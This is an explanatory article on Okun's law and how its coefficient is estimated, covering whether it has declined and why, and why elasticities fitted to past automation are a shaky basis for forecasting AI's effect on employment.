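# Okun's coefficient and forecasting AI's effect on employment from past automation

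## What do Okun's coefficient and an AI-to-employment elasticity measure?

Okun's law is the observed tendency of unemployment to fall when a country's output grows faster than usual and to rise when output grows more slowly. The American economist Arthur Okun reported the pattern in 1962. Okun's coefficient, the number that gives the pattern's size, still appears in macroeconomics textbooks. Despite its name, the law is only a regularity in past data. Economists estimate the coefficient by fitting a line to historical figures for real GDP (a country's total output, adjusted for inflation) and the unemployment rate.

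An AI-to-employment elasticity would similarly be the percentage change in employment that goes with a one percent change in some measure of AI, such as how capable the systems are, how widely firms use them or how much productivity they add. The record of AI and jobs is still short, so a forecaster may want to estimate how employment responded to earlier automation and assume that it will respond to AI in the same way. But by the usual account, even Okun's coefficient, which is well studied, has fallen from about 3 to about 2 since Okun's day, so an elasticity estimated from industrial robots or office computers might change too.

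### The two forms of Okun's law

The difference form relates the change in unemployment to the growth of output:

change in the unemployment rate = a + b × output growth

Here a is a constant and b is negative. Edward Knotek, in *How Useful Is Okun's Law?* (2007), fitted this equation to quarterly US figures for 1948–60, roughly the period Okun studied, and found:

change in the unemployment rate = 0.30 − 0.07 × output growth

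Growth is annualised, meaning it is the rate at which output would grow over a full year if the quarter's pace continued. With no growth, unemployment rises by 0.3 percentage points a quarter, or 1.2 points over a year. Each percentage point of growth reduces the quarterly change by 0.07 points. At 2 percent growth, unemployment therefore rises by 0.16 points in the quarter (0.3 − 0.07 × 2), and at 6 percent it falls by 0.12 points.

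Break-even growth is the rate of output growth at which unemployment stays constant. Setting the left side of the equation to zero gives −a/b, in this case 0.30/0.07, or about 4.3 percent a year. Break-even growth is normally above zero because the labour force grows and each worker produces more over time, so output has to grow just to keep the same share of people in work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that without AI, US output per worker would grow by 1.67 percent a year and the labour force by 0.33 percent, which puts break-even growth at about 2 percent. If AI added one percentage point to the growth of output per worker, break-even growth would be about 3 percent.

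The gap form compares levels instead:

unemployment rate − natural rate = b × output gap

The natural rate is an economy's long-run unemployment rate. The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below its long-run level, called potential output. In *Okun's Law*, Ball, Leigh and Loungani (2016) derive the difference form from the gap form. They assume that the natural rate is constant and that potential output grows at a steady pace, then subtract last period's gap equation from this period's. In the resulting equation, a equals −b times the growth rate of potential output, so break-even growth, −a/b, equals that growth rate.

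The levels form requires estimates of potential output and the natural rate of unemployment, which nobody can observe. Ball and colleagues estimate them by fitting smooth trends to output and unemployment. A deep slump like that of 2008 pulls these trends away from their true long-run levels, so the method counts part of the slump as a loss of potential output. The difference form avoids these estimates, but it assumes that the natural rate and the growth rate of potential output are constant.

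The coefficient b is the product of the percentage by which employment rises when output rises by one percent and the number of percentage points by which the unemployment rate falls when employment rises by one percent. If firms could change their staff at no cost, a standard calculation from labour's share of income implies that one percent more output would require 1.5 percent more workers. With a fixed labour force, unemployment would then fall by about 1.5 points. The US estimates of Ball and colleagues are far smaller, around 0.4 or 0.5, because hiring and training are costly, so firms first have existing staff work longer and harder, and because better job prospects draw people into the labour force who had not been looking for work.

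### Slope and ratio

Economists quote Okun's coefficient in two ways. The Okun slope is the change in the unemployment rate, in percentage points, that goes with one percent more output. The Okun ratio is the inverse, the percentage change in output that goes with a one-point change in the unemployment rate. A ratio of 3 to 1 corresponds to a slope of about −0.33, and 2 to 1 to a slope of −0.5, so when the ratio falls from 3 to 2, unemployment has become about 50 percent more responsive to output. A reader told only that "Okun's coefficient has declined" cannot tell whether unemployment has become more or less responsive.

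Knotek's −0.07 isn't directly comparable with −0.5 because it refers to annualised growth. One percent more output within a single quarter is about four points of annualised growth, so the comparable slope is 4 × −0.07, or −0.28. That is a ratio of about 3.6 percent of output to one point of unemployment.

The estimate also depends on how much time the economist allows for unemployment to respond. Using quarterly changes for the United States from 1948, Ball and colleagues get a slope of −0.29 when they include only output growth in the same quarter. When they add growth in the two previous quarters, the effects sum to −0.44. These slopes correspond to ratios of about 3.4 and 2.3, even though both come from the same country and period.

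The estimated ratio of output to unemployment also depends on which variable the equation predicts. The line that best predicts unemployment from output differs from the one that best predicts output from unemployment, because each keeps the errors small in its own variable. Ball and colleagues point out that a given change in unemployment corresponds to a smaller change in output when output is on the left of the equation. Their same-quarter equation, which predicts unemployment from output, shows roughly how much smaller. In a regression with two variables, multiplying the slopes of the two lines gives R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for. With a slope of −0.29 and an R² of 0.48, inverting the slope gives a ratio of 3.4 to 1, while predicting output from unemployment would give about 0.48/0.29, or 1.7 to 1. That difference is larger than the whole supposed fall in the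 ratio from 3 to 2, so two estimates are comparable only if they came from the same kind of equation.

### From AI capability to jobs

An elasticity is the ratio of two percentage changes. If employment falls by 2 percent when AI use rises by 10 percent, the elasticity is −0.2. Okun's coefficient is similar, but its outcome is the change in the unemployment rate, in percentage points. The difference matters when people give up looking for work, because they no longer count as unemployed even though employment stays lower.

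An AI-to-employment elasticity combines at least five steps into one number. AI systems become able to do certain tasks (capability), and firms start using them (adoption). Output rises relative to the labour and capital used to produce it (productivity). Machines take over work that people did (displacement), and those people find other work or fail to (re-employment).

Korinek and colleagues model each step separately, so each one's contribution is visible. In their middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, at the start of 2030. Firms use it in 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, and each use cuts the cost by 0.45 in logarithms, or a little over a third. Labour receives 60 percent of national income, so the gain in productivity is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. If firms used the same AI systems in only 20 percent of instances,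 the gain would be half as large. An elasticity with respect to capability therefore depends on how fast firms are assumed to adopt AI.

The same 3 percent productivity gain can come with different losses of work, because the model uses the same productivity formula whether AI helps a worker do a task faster or does the task outright. AI is involved in 12 percent of all task instances in this scenario (0.30 × 0.40). If it does a quarter of those outright, 3 percent of the work that people did passes to machines. If it does three quarters, the share rises to 9 percent, with the same first-order productivity gain. Korinek and colleagues also allow for reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which people are employed. If one new task appeared for every two that machines took over, the net losses would be 1.5 and 4.5 percent.

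AI's effect on employment also depends on how strongly sales grow when prices fall. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) varies this response in a simulated labour market where firms can take on AI workers as well as people. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the response is weak (a demand elasticity of 1.5), but by only 0.7 points when it is strong (4.0), because firms expand and take on both people and AI. AI does about a third of the work in either case. The simulation is weak evidence about the size of any real effect, but it shows that the amount of work AI does is a poor guide to displacement unless one also knows how much demand can grow.

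Even in the simulation with heavy job losses, reduced hiring accounts for more of the losses than layoffs do. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds a similar pattern in US data. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater AI exposure, a score for how much AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving or losing jobs at a faster pace.

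How long displaced workers take to find new jobs may depend on how quickly automation displaces them. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain only a limited number of people at a time. In its reference case, shortening the adoption period by 70 percent raises the share of displaced workers who persistently leave the labour force from 8 to 26 percent, even though the eventual amount of automation is the same. If the same happens in real economies, an elasticity estimated from a slowly adopted technology would understate the employment losses from a quickly adopted one.

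Dividing the last quantity by the first hides all these steps. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 8 percent higher because of AI, and employment in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) is 4 percent lower. Someone who saw only those two outcomes could report an elasticity of −0.5. The elasticity for total employment would be much closer to zero, since displaced workers in the model mostly move to other occupations.

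### Reduced forms, drift, breaks and extrapolation

Economists call a fitted relation like this a reduced-form estimate. It measures how two quantities have moved together, without modelling the causes that link them. That can be enough for forecasting as long as those causes don't change.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, illustrates how misleading such an estimate could be for AI. Gan scores occupations by how much of their work consists of producing a first version of something, such as code or a report, rather than judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations with more of the first kind of work have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, so their slower growth after 2022 may not be an effect of generative AI. Comparing occupations only with others in the same family shrinks the coefficient for 2019–25 from about −0.70 to −0.14. Gan warns that a coefficient fitted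 to occupational employment mixes the replacement of workers with changes in output, the supply and make-up of the workforce, and the tasks an occupation involves.

Coefficient drift is gradual change in the size of an estimated relation. Economists look for it by re-estimating the relation over a moving window of years. A structural break is a sudden and lasting change in a relation or in the average level of a series. The simplest test is to fit the equation separately to data from before and after a chosen date, as Ball and colleagues do for Okun's law at 1984, and check whether the two coefficients differ by more than chance would explain.

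An Okun coefficient estimated over a short period can wrongly suggest that the relationship between output and unemployment has changed. Dylan Jacobs and Pawel Krolikowski, in the Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026), fit the difference form to US data from 1948 to mid-2022 and get a coefficient of −0.067. For the next three years they get +0.036, as if growth had begun to raise unemployment. The recent data fall within the historical pattern once they add the previous two quarters of output growth and of unemployment changes, so the odd coefficient came largely from leaving out delayed effects.

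Extrapolation means using a fitted relation outside the range of the data behind it. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030. At that rate, Knotek's equation has unemployment falling by 0.75 percentage points a quarter, which would bring a 4 percent rate to zero in about sixteen months. In the scenario, however, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The equation fails because it keeps break-even growth fixed at 4.3 percent, while AI in the scenario is raising the economy's capacity to produce without more workers.

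An elasticity can fail in the same way. Suppose employment had an elasticity of −0.1 with respect to the number of robots, over years in which that number rose by half. The implied job loss is 4 percent. If a measure of AI rises a hundredfold, the same elasticity implies a loss of 37 percent, but the robot data offer hardly any support for that figure. Theory also gives no reason to expect the elasticity to stay constant. In Gan's model, the elasticity of human work with respect to AI capability, for a given amount of output, is −σ(1 − ψ), where σ measures how easily AI substitutes for people and ψ is the human share of the cost. If σ is 2, the elasticity is −0.2 when people account for 90 percent of the cost and −1 when they account for half. So an estimate from the early years of a technology could be much too small later on, even if the technology substituted for people no more easily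 than before.

### Why the comparison is tempting

Okun's law became popular because it was useful to policy advisers. In 1962, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Okun's Law*, President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers was trying to persuade him to stimulate an economy that was producing well below its capacity. A rule that converted unemployment into lost output let the Council estimate how much the economy would lose without a stimulus. In 1971, a Brookings paper, *Labor Force Structure, Potential Output, and Productivity*, listed the law among economists' "handiest tools".

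Like Okun's coefficient, a fitted elasticity for AI takes a measure of economic activity that forecasters already track and converts it into jobs with one multiplication. *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) uses a rule that unemployment rises 0.3 points for each percentage point of technology-driven productivity growth, which is about the size of the same-quarter Okun slope but has the opposite sign. The signs differ because Okun's law mainly describes firms hiring more workers to meet higher demand, while the Goldman Sachs rule concerns firms that can meet the same demand with fewer workers.

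## Has Okun's coefficient declined?

The usual claim that Okun's coefficient fell from about 3 to about 2 compares Okun's own figure with later ones. Okun based his figure on regressions using early post-war US data. *Okun's Law over the Business Cycle* (Owyang and Sekhposyan, 2012) describes two of them. In the first, Okun regressed the quarterly change in unemployment on output growth in the same quarter for 1947–60 and found a slope of −0.30. In the second, he regressed the level of unemployment on the output gap for 1953–60 and found a slope of −0.36. Inverting these slopes gives ratios of 3.3 and 2.8, and Okun settled on 3. He wrote that each percentage point of unemployment above 4 percent had been associated with about 3 percent less output.

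Andrew Abel and Ben Bernanke's textbook *Macroeconomics* gives a ratio of about 2 for more recent data. Freeman (2000), in *Regional Tests of Okun's Law*, also writes that estimates at the time were closer to 2 than to 3, and suggests that the growth of service jobs may explain this. Freeman quotes a 1981 passage in which Okun himself wrote that the three-to-one ratio "no longer approximated reality" in the late 1970s.

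If the ratio had fallen from 3 to 2, a recession that took output 4 percent below potential would once have added 1.3 points to the unemployment rate and would now add 2. Knotek, however, found that unemployment in the United States had become less responsive to output. His estimated slope shrank by about two fifths between the early post-war years and 2007. Much of this conflict comes from how economists estimate the coefficient.

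### Two lines through the same data

Okun predicted unemployment from output and then inverted the slope. Freeman, like many later economists, predicted output from unemployment, which gives the ratio directly. Using annual US data for 1959–97, with slow trends and very short fluctuations filtered out, he got a ratio of 1.99. To look for a decline, he split the period and got 1.96 for 1959–77 and 2.02 for 1978–97. By this method, the ratio was already about 2 in a period that began before Okun's data ended.

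The difference follows from the rule that the two slopes multiply to R², which comes from their formulas. Write u for the change in unemployment and y for output growth. Their covariance, cov(u, y), measures how far they move together, and the variance of each, var(u) or var(y), measures how widely it is spread around its own average. Then:

slope of unemployment on output = cov(u, y) / var(y)

slope of output on unemployment = cov(u, y) / var(u)

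product of the two slopes = cov(u, y)² / (var(u) × var(y)) = r² = R²

Here r is the correlation between u and y. The ratio from the second line is therefore r² times the ratio from inverting the first. The two ratios agree only if the correlation is perfect, meaning every quarter falls exactly on the line. Charles Plosser and William Schwert pointed this out in 1979. According to Owyang and Sekhposyan, Plosser and Schwert predicted output from unemployment for 1953–70 and got 1.6, about half the textbook figure.

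Okun's own regression shows how much this matters. Its slope is 0.30, ignoring the sign, and the correlation usually quoted for his data is 0.79. Inverting the slope gives 1/0.30, or 3.3, while predicting output from unemployment gives 0.79²/0.30, or 2.1. The 55 quarters of data behind Okun's 1962 rule could therefore also have produced a two-to-one rule.

Annual data give almost the same pair of numbers. Gregory Mankiw's macroeconomics textbook plots yearly US figures that have a correlation of −0.84, and Knotek's slope for annual data is about −0.35. The two sources cover somewhat different periods, but together their figures imply a ratio of 2.9 by inversion and 2.0 by direct estimation. Mankiw's plot has unemployment on the horizontal axis, so fitting a line to it in the usual way gives the lower ratio.

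The lines differ because unemployment also changes for reasons other than output, such as people leaving the labour force, and because surveys measure it with error. In quarters when unemployment rises by a full point, these other influences have usually contributed to the rise. The average shortfall in output in such quarters is therefore smaller than the 3.3 percent obtained by inverting Okun's slope, which wrongly attributes the whole rise to output.

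The better ratio depends on its use. The line that predicts output gives the best guess of output growth when unemployment is one point higher. The inverted slope is better for estimating how much extra output would lower unemployment by a point, provided that output drives unemployment and other influences stay the same. Comparing one kind of ratio from the 1960s with the other kind from the 1990s doesn't show whether the economy changed.

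Even two ratios of Freeman's kind can differ when unemployment responds to output by the same amount. For example, the slope of unemployment on output could stay at −0.30 while noisier unemployment reduced the size of the correlation from 0.79 to 0.70. The ratio from regressing output on unemployment would then fall from 2.1 to 1.6.

### Adding earlier quarters

The coefficient can also appear to have fallen when an estimate allows less time for unemployment to respond to output growth. Ball and colleagues re-estimated the slope for Okun's period, using the output data available in 1965. They got −0.31 with same-quarter growth alone and −0.44 when they added growth in the two previous quarters. Both figures are close to their slopes for 1948–2013, so adding the earlier quarters changes the estimate far more than adding half a century of new data does.

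They therefore attribute the old figure to a modest error in Okun's equation, which allowed no time for firms to adjust their staff. Swapping the two variables in the regression would also have been enough to lower the ratio to about 2. If a textbook gives 3 as the old value and 2 as the new one, the difference probably comes from the methods used.

Results that look different can agree after adjusting for method. Freeman's annual regression has a ratio of 1.99 and an R² of 0.82, so swapping the variables gives a slope of 0.82/1.99, or 0.41 in absolute value. An earlier, 2013 version of the paper by Ball and colleagues reports a slope of −0.41 for annual data. Inverting either slope gives a ratio of 2.4.

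Later data also still show a ratio near 3. In the 2013 version, Ball and colleagues compare professional forecasters' errors about unemployment with their errors about output over the next four quarters, which avoids having to estimate potential output. For forecasts made from 1971 to 2011, the slope is −0.32, which inverts to a ratio of 3.1.

### Rolling windows

Knotek's evidence for a weaker response comes from rolling regressions over a 13-year window, about the length of Okun's sample, moved forward one quarter at a time. The slope on annualised growth shrank from −0.068 in the earliest window to −0.040 in the window ending in 2007. One percent more output within a quarter therefore went with a fall in the unemployment rate of 0.27 percentage points in the earliest window and 0.16 in the later one. The ratio of extra output to the fall in unemployment rose from 3.7 to about 6.

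Part of this may be a change in timing. Owyang and Sekhposyan note that Knotek also found a weaker correlation between unemployment and growth in the same quarter, but a stronger one with growth in earlier quarters. If firms take longer to adjust, the same-quarter slope shrinks even when unemployment eventually changes as much as before. The San Francisco Fed's *Interpreting Deviations from Okun's Law* attributes such delays to firms that adjust hours and equipment use before staff.

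The decline also proved short-lived. Owyang and Sekhposyan ran rolling regressions on data up to the end of 2011, using 12-year windows so that most would contain a recession. Their slope was about −0.15 just before the recession of 2007–09, close to Knotek's last estimate, and −0.34 after it. The slope had been about as small as −0.15 once before, in the mid-1970s, and about as large as −0.34 in the mid-1990s. Knotek's data happened to end when the slope was small for the second time.

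Estimates from shorter windows vary more. Brent Meyer and Murat Tasci, in the Cleveland Fed's *An Unstable Okun's Law, Not the Best Rule of Thumb* (2012), used ten-year windows. Their slope changes sign in the late 1990s, which would imply that faster growth raised unemployment. The sign still changed when they measured output by gross domestic income, which is calculated from data on incomes. Replacing the unemployment rate with the share of the population in work did not produce a stable slope either. In the gap form the slope never changes sign, although its size varies a good deal over time and with the method used to estimate the gaps.

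A window without a recession contains little information about the slope. When growth stays between 2 and 4 percent, for example, both series move little, and measurement error accounts for more of the movement. Other things equal, halving the spread of growth doubles the slope's standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty. The slope is also closer to zero in such periods. Owyang and Sekhposyan estimate −0.17 outside recessions, compared with −0.29 for all quarters, so sampling error can more easily make the estimate positive.

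Meyer and Tasci show the same effect on break-even growth, the growth needed to hold unemployment steady. They put it at 3.4 percent a year over 1948–2011, but their rolling estimate dips sharply in the early 2000s, when the ten-year window contained no recession. Break-even growth itself is unlikely to have fallen and recovered so abruptly. Their conclusion that the law is a poor rule of thumb is reasonable for anyone who must estimate it from ten years of data, but the unstable estimates are weaker evidence that the economy itself changed so much.

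Rolling estimates can also appear to show a trend when there is none. Two neighbouring ten-year windows share 39 of their 40 quarters, so one unusual quarter affects forty estimates in a row. Only six such windows fit without overlapping in the 64 years that Meyer and Tasci cover. Ball and colleagues object that how much instability graphs of rolling estimates show depends heavily on window length, and they prefer formal tests for a break at an unknown date.

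However, formal tests do not establish when any change occurred. Owyang and Sekhposyan apply one to each form of the law. With same-quarter growth, the most likely break in the slope is in early 1983. With the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the output gap, it is in early 1975. Both results are only weakly significant (p = 0.07), and a different estimate of the output gap gives no sign of a break in the slope. When they include past growth and past unemployment changes, they find a highly significant break in 2002. If the coefficient had fallen once and permanently, these tests should give more similar dates.

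Revisions to the data can remove a supposed break. Based on the first figures for 2009, several economists thought that unemployment had risen much more than Okun's law implied. Statisticians later revised that year's output down, and according to Ball and colleagues the anomaly disappeared. Owyang and Sekhposyan compared the figures for 2002–10 published in January 2011 with those published a year later, and found that the typical revision to output growth was ten times as large as the typical revision to unemployment.

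### The case for stability

Ball and colleagues defend Okun's law with data for 1948–2013. They estimate a US slope of −0.4 or −0.5. Output accounts for about 80 percent of the short-run variation in unemployment in annual data, and 87 percent in quarterly data when two earlier quarters are included. They conclude that a fixed coefficient is a good approximation.

Their method makes that conclusion more likely, mostly for sensible reasons. They use long samples, which contain many recessions, and they let unemployment respond with a delay. Their preferred gap form, unlike the difference form, also lets potential output and the natural rate change over time. If potential growth slows from 4 to 3 percent a year, a difference-form line fitted across both periods can get the slope wrong even though unemployment's response to the output gap is unchanged.

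But flexible trends can hide real changes. In the 2013 version, Ball and colleagues estimate that the natural rate of unemployment was 8.7 percent in 2011, up from about 5 percent in the early 2000s, while the Congressional Budget Office's estimate at the time was below 6 percent. To check whether this affected the slope, Ball and colleagues held the natural rate and potential growth at their 2007 values in later years. The slope was −0.40 instead of −0.41, so this problem seems to have little effect on the coefficient.

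The budget office's series gives an even closer fit, with a slope of −0.55 and an R² of 0.89 for 1980–2011. Ball and colleagues warn against relying on it because the office uses a version of Okun's law to construct the series. The same caution applies to other estimates based on it, including those of Owyang and Sekhposyan.

Ball and colleagues reached different conclusions about whether the US slope is constant in the 2013 and 2016 versions of their paper. In 2013, using annual data, they could not reject a constant slope, because chance could easily explain the difference between their estimates of −0.35 for 1948–79 and −0.41 for 1980–2011. In 2016, using quarterly data, they rejected it. The slope went from −0.48 before 1984 to −0.62 from 1984 on in the gap form, and from −0.42 to −0.52 in the difference form. When they estimated the break date from the data, they found a break in 2003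 in the gap form, with a slope of −0.48 before and −0.78 after.

They still call the law "fairly stable" because allowing for these changes hardly improves the fit. Separate slopes before and after 1984 leave the R² of the gap equation at 0.87, and a break in 2003 raises it only to 0.89. However, R² is not very sensitive to a change in slope. If an economist uses a slope that is wrong by a fraction d, the variation explained by output falls by a fraction d². A slope that is 20 percent too small therefore reduces the explained variation by only 4 percent (0.2² = 0.04), lowering an R² of 0.87 to about 0.84, even though every predicted change in unemployment is 20 percent too small.

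Errors of that kind can be large in a deep recession. From the end of 2006 to the end of 2009, US unemployment rose by 5.5 points, while the equation with a fixed coefficient gives a rise of 4.3. The 1.2-point difference is about 1.8 million people in a labour force of some 154 million. In the first quarter of 2009 alone, unemployment rose by 1.4 points, while the basic difference form gives a rise of 0.7. Ball and colleagues have a strong case that unemployment still follows output, but a fixed coefficient may be less reliable for forecasting how much unemployment will change.

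They also accept one clear departure from the law. Between the end of 2011 and the end of 2014, the US output gap widened by about two percentage points, measured against trends from before the recession. The law implied that unemployment would rise slightly, but the gap between unemployment and its natural rate shrank by almost three points. Employment changed as output implied, and the unexpected drop in unemployment came from an unusual fall in the share of people in the labour force.

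### The weight of 2020

The pandemic made the coefficient still harder to track. In the second quarter of 2020, US output fell by about 8 percent and unemployment rose from 3.8 to 13.0 percent. In the third quarter, output rose by about 8 percent and unemployment fell to 8.8 percent. Dividing the change in unemployment by the change in output gives a slope of about −1.2 for the collapse and −0.5 for the rebound, both much steeper than the usual same-quarter estimate of −0.29.

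Regression gives extreme quarters a lot of weight because it uses squared distances from the average. A rough calculation might start with 250 ordinary quarters with a slope of −0.29, in which growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point, about the post-war US figure. The squared distances of growth from its average add up to 250. The two pandemic quarters add about 130, a third of the new total. Including them moves the slope from −0.29 to about −0.48 and the inverted ratio from 3.4 to 2.1, so two quarters are enough to produce the whole textbook decline.

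The effect is even greater in a ten-year window. If growth in the other 38 quarters has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the two pandemic quarters account for about nine tenths of the variation in growth, so the slope describes little more than mid-2020. Every ten-year window that includes those quarters and ends before 2030 will have this problem. An apparent shift in the coefficient after 2020 is good evidence of a real change only if it remains without those two quarters.

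Estimates from outside those two quarters show little sign of a lasting shift. Jacobs and Krolikowski report a coefficient of −0.067 for 1948 to mid-2022. This is equivalent to −0.27 for one percent more output within a quarter, which is close to Okun's −0.30 and the −0.29 for data ending in 2011. The calculation above implies that the pandemic quarters had little weight in their estimate. Their positive coefficient for the next three years isn't evidence of a shift either, because three years without a recession are too few to distinguish a change in the slope from an imprecise estimate.

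### Which claims of decline survive

Each comparison below keeps the form of the equation fixed. All slopes are for one percent more output, so Knotek's are four times the published figures.

| Source | What the estimate measures | Earlier | Later | Response of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | US slope, same-quarter growth | −0.31 (1948–60) | −0.29 (1948–2013) | Almost unchanged |
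| Freeman | US ratio, predicting output from unemployment | 1.96 (1959–77) | 2.02 (1978–97) | Almost unchanged |
| Knotek | US slope, 13-year windows | −0.27 (earliest window) | −0.16 (window ending 2007) | Weaker |
| Owyang and Sekhposyan | US slope, 12-year windows | −0.15 (before the 2007–09 recession) | −0.34 (after it) | Stronger |
| Ball and colleagues | US slope, gap form with earlier quarters | −0.48 (1948–83) | −0.62 (1984–2014) | Stronger |
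| Ball and colleagues | Average slope in 20 countries, gap form | −0.44 (1980–96) | −0.34 (1997–2013) | Weaker |

These estimates give little support to the textbook account of the decline. Between Okun's time and the 1990s, when 2 had become the standard figure, Freeman's ratio and the same-quarter slope both changed by much less than that account requires. A ratio of 2 is a reasonable modern estimate, but by the same methods it would also have been reasonable in 1962.

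A smaller and later fall in the US ratio has better support. The gap-form slopes of −0.48 and −0.62 correspond to ratios of 2.1 and 1.6, a difference that chance does not readily explain. The break in 2003 implies a bigger fall, from 2.1 to 1.3, but that estimate is less reliable because the later period covers only about a decade and is dominated by one severe recession. Choosing the date at which the two slopes differ most also tends to exaggerate the difference.

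Knotek's finding that unemployment had become less responsive to output holds for the same-quarter slope up to 2007, but the next few years of data do not support a long-run decline. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2007 would have expected a small rise in unemployment for each percent of lost output. In the recession that followed, that rise was unusually large.

Outside the United States, the average slope shrank, so the ratio rose from about 2.3 to 2.9, which is almost the reverse of the textbook account. Ball and colleagues tested quarterly data for a break at an unknown date and found one in 13 of the 20 countries. The slope became smaller in eight of them but larger in five, and the breaks occurred between 1985 (Canada) and 2008 (Germany and France).

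Differences between countries are much larger than most of these changes. In the 2013 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues report slopes from −0.15 for Japan to −0.85 for Spain. The US figure, −0.45, is roughly halfway between. They link Japan's small slope to a tradition of lifetime employment and Spain's large one to the widespread use of temporary contracts. Japan was one of only two countries where the slope became significantly larger between the first and second halves of their data, but it stayed below 0.2 in size throughout.

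## Why does Okun's coefficient change?

When output falls, an economy adjusts through higher unemployment and through changes in working hours, output per hour and the size of the labour force. Okun's coefficient depends on how much of the adjustment takes each form, which varies between countries and over time.

### The components of output

Output equals the product of five terms:

output = output per hour × hours per worker × employment rate × participation rate × working-age population

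The employment rate here is the share of the labour force in work, which is one minus the unemployment rate. The participation rate is the share of the working-age population in the labour force. The equation is true by definition, because everything on the right except output cancels. For small changes, the percentage changes in the five terms add up to the percentage change in output.

The working-age population hardly responds to the business cycle, so if output falls 1 percent below trend, the other four terms must account for the whole 1 percent. According to *The Demise of Okun's Law and of Procyclical Fluctuations* (Gordon, 2010), Okun originally attributed one third to the employment rate, one third to output per hour, and one sixth each to hours per worker and participation. When the employment rate falls by a third of a percent, unemployment rises by about a third of a percentage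 point. The Okun ratio is therefore roughly one divided by the employment rate's share, or 3 in this case.

A change in any other component can change the employment rate's share. Suppose output per hour stopped falling in recessions and the other three components fell more, all by the same proportion, to make up the difference. The employment rate's share would rise from a third to a half, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 2. The textbook decline could have happened this way, although differences in method explain most of it.

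Okun (1973), in *Upward Mobility in a High-pressure Economy*, calculated the ratio from its components. Lowering unemployment from 5 to 4 percent of the labour force raises employment from 95 to 96 percent, an increase of 1.05 percent. Longer working weeks add 0.40 percent to total hours, and people drawn into the labour force add 0.65 percent, so total hours rise by 2.10 percent. Okun estimated that output rises 1.5 times as much as hours in the first year, or by 3.15 percent. Over about three years, the multiple falls to 1⅓ and the gain in output falls to 2.8 percent.

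Okun's overall ratio was more reliable than his breakdown of it. In 1962 he guessed that for every ten extra people recorded as unemployed, three more weren't looking for work but would take a job if one were available. By 1973 he accepted an estimate of about six. The ratio stayed near 3 because he had originally calculated the productivity part as whatever the other parts left unexplained, so he had counted some extra labour as extra productivity.

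In *Okun's Law: Theoretical Foundations and Revised Estimates*, Martin Prachowny (1993) estimated that a one-point fall in unemployment by itself raises output by about 0.7 percent. The usual estimate of 3 percent also includes the changes in hours, labour supply and productivity that usually come with the fall. Multiplying a 1.05 percent rise in the number of workers by labour's share of income, the standard calculation, also gives about 0.7 percent.

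The estimate is uncertain, however. Attfield and Silverstone (1997), in *Okun's Coefficient*, analyzed the same data using a method designed for series that move together in the long run. For one of Prachowny's two data sets, they got a figure much closer to 2.25 than to 0.7.

Still, the distinction between the two kinds of estimate matters for policy. The ratio of 3 helps estimate how much output an economy loses in a recession, but it would greatly exaggerate the gain from a programme that placed unemployed people in jobs without changing anyone else's hours or productivity.

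### When productivity fell instead: 1974

The oil embargo of 1973–74 shows how far one component can make the rule's prediction wrong. Between the last quarter of 1973 and the second quarter of 1974, US output fell by 2.2 percent. Potential output kept growing, so the gap between the two widened by 4.4 percentage points. Under Okun's 3-to-1 ratio, unemployment should have risen by 1.5 points, but it rose by only 0.4.

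Okun (1974), in *Unemployment and Output in 1974*, found that average weekly hours fell by 0.8 percent, slightly more than the 0.6 percent that the rule implied. The labour force was only about 0.26 percent below its trend. But output per hour fell by 1.7 percent when it should have risen slightly, and Okun could find no comparable two-quarter fall in the previous generation.

He concluded that firms had expected the energy crisis to be brief and had kept hiring for the demand they expected afterwards. Fuel shortages could explain at most $3 billion of a productivity shortfall of at least $15 billion. He also expected firms to cut staff once they saw that the slump would last, which would bring unemployment back towards the rule by mid-1975. So how much unemployment rises for a given fall in output depends partly on how long employers think the fall will last.

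### Labour hoarding and the productivity cycle

Labour hoarding is when firms keep more workers in a slump than they need for current production. Okun attributed it to contracts, the cost of hiring and firing, and the value of skills learned on the job. Hoarding makes output per hour fall in recessions and rise in recoveries. If firms hoard less, employment and hours fall more for a given drop in output.

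Gordon looked for such a change by estimating how each component responds when output deviates from its trend, before and after 1986. His equations allow for delays and for firms' tendency to hire too many people late in an expansion. The table compares his results with Okun's. Each figure is the percentage change that goes with one percent more output, relative to trend.

| Component | Okun, 1962 | Okun, 1973 (first year) | Gordon, 1954–86 | Gordon, 1986–2010 |
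|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Output per hour | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Hours per worker | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Participation rate | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The employment-rate figures imply that the Okun ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.6. Using a different method, Ball and colleagues found that it fell by a similar amount around 1984, from 2.1 to 1.6. Meanwhile, productivity almost stopped following the business cycle.

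Gordon's evidence for a break is weaker than his title suggests. The changes in total hours and in productivity were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and of the three components of hours, only the employment rate came close. The figures for 1986–2010 also add up to 1.26, although by definition the components should add up to about 1. He fitted a separate equation to each one without constraining their sum. When he measured output from income data and hours from the household survey, the response of total hours rose only from 0.65 to 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 1.20 in his main estimates.

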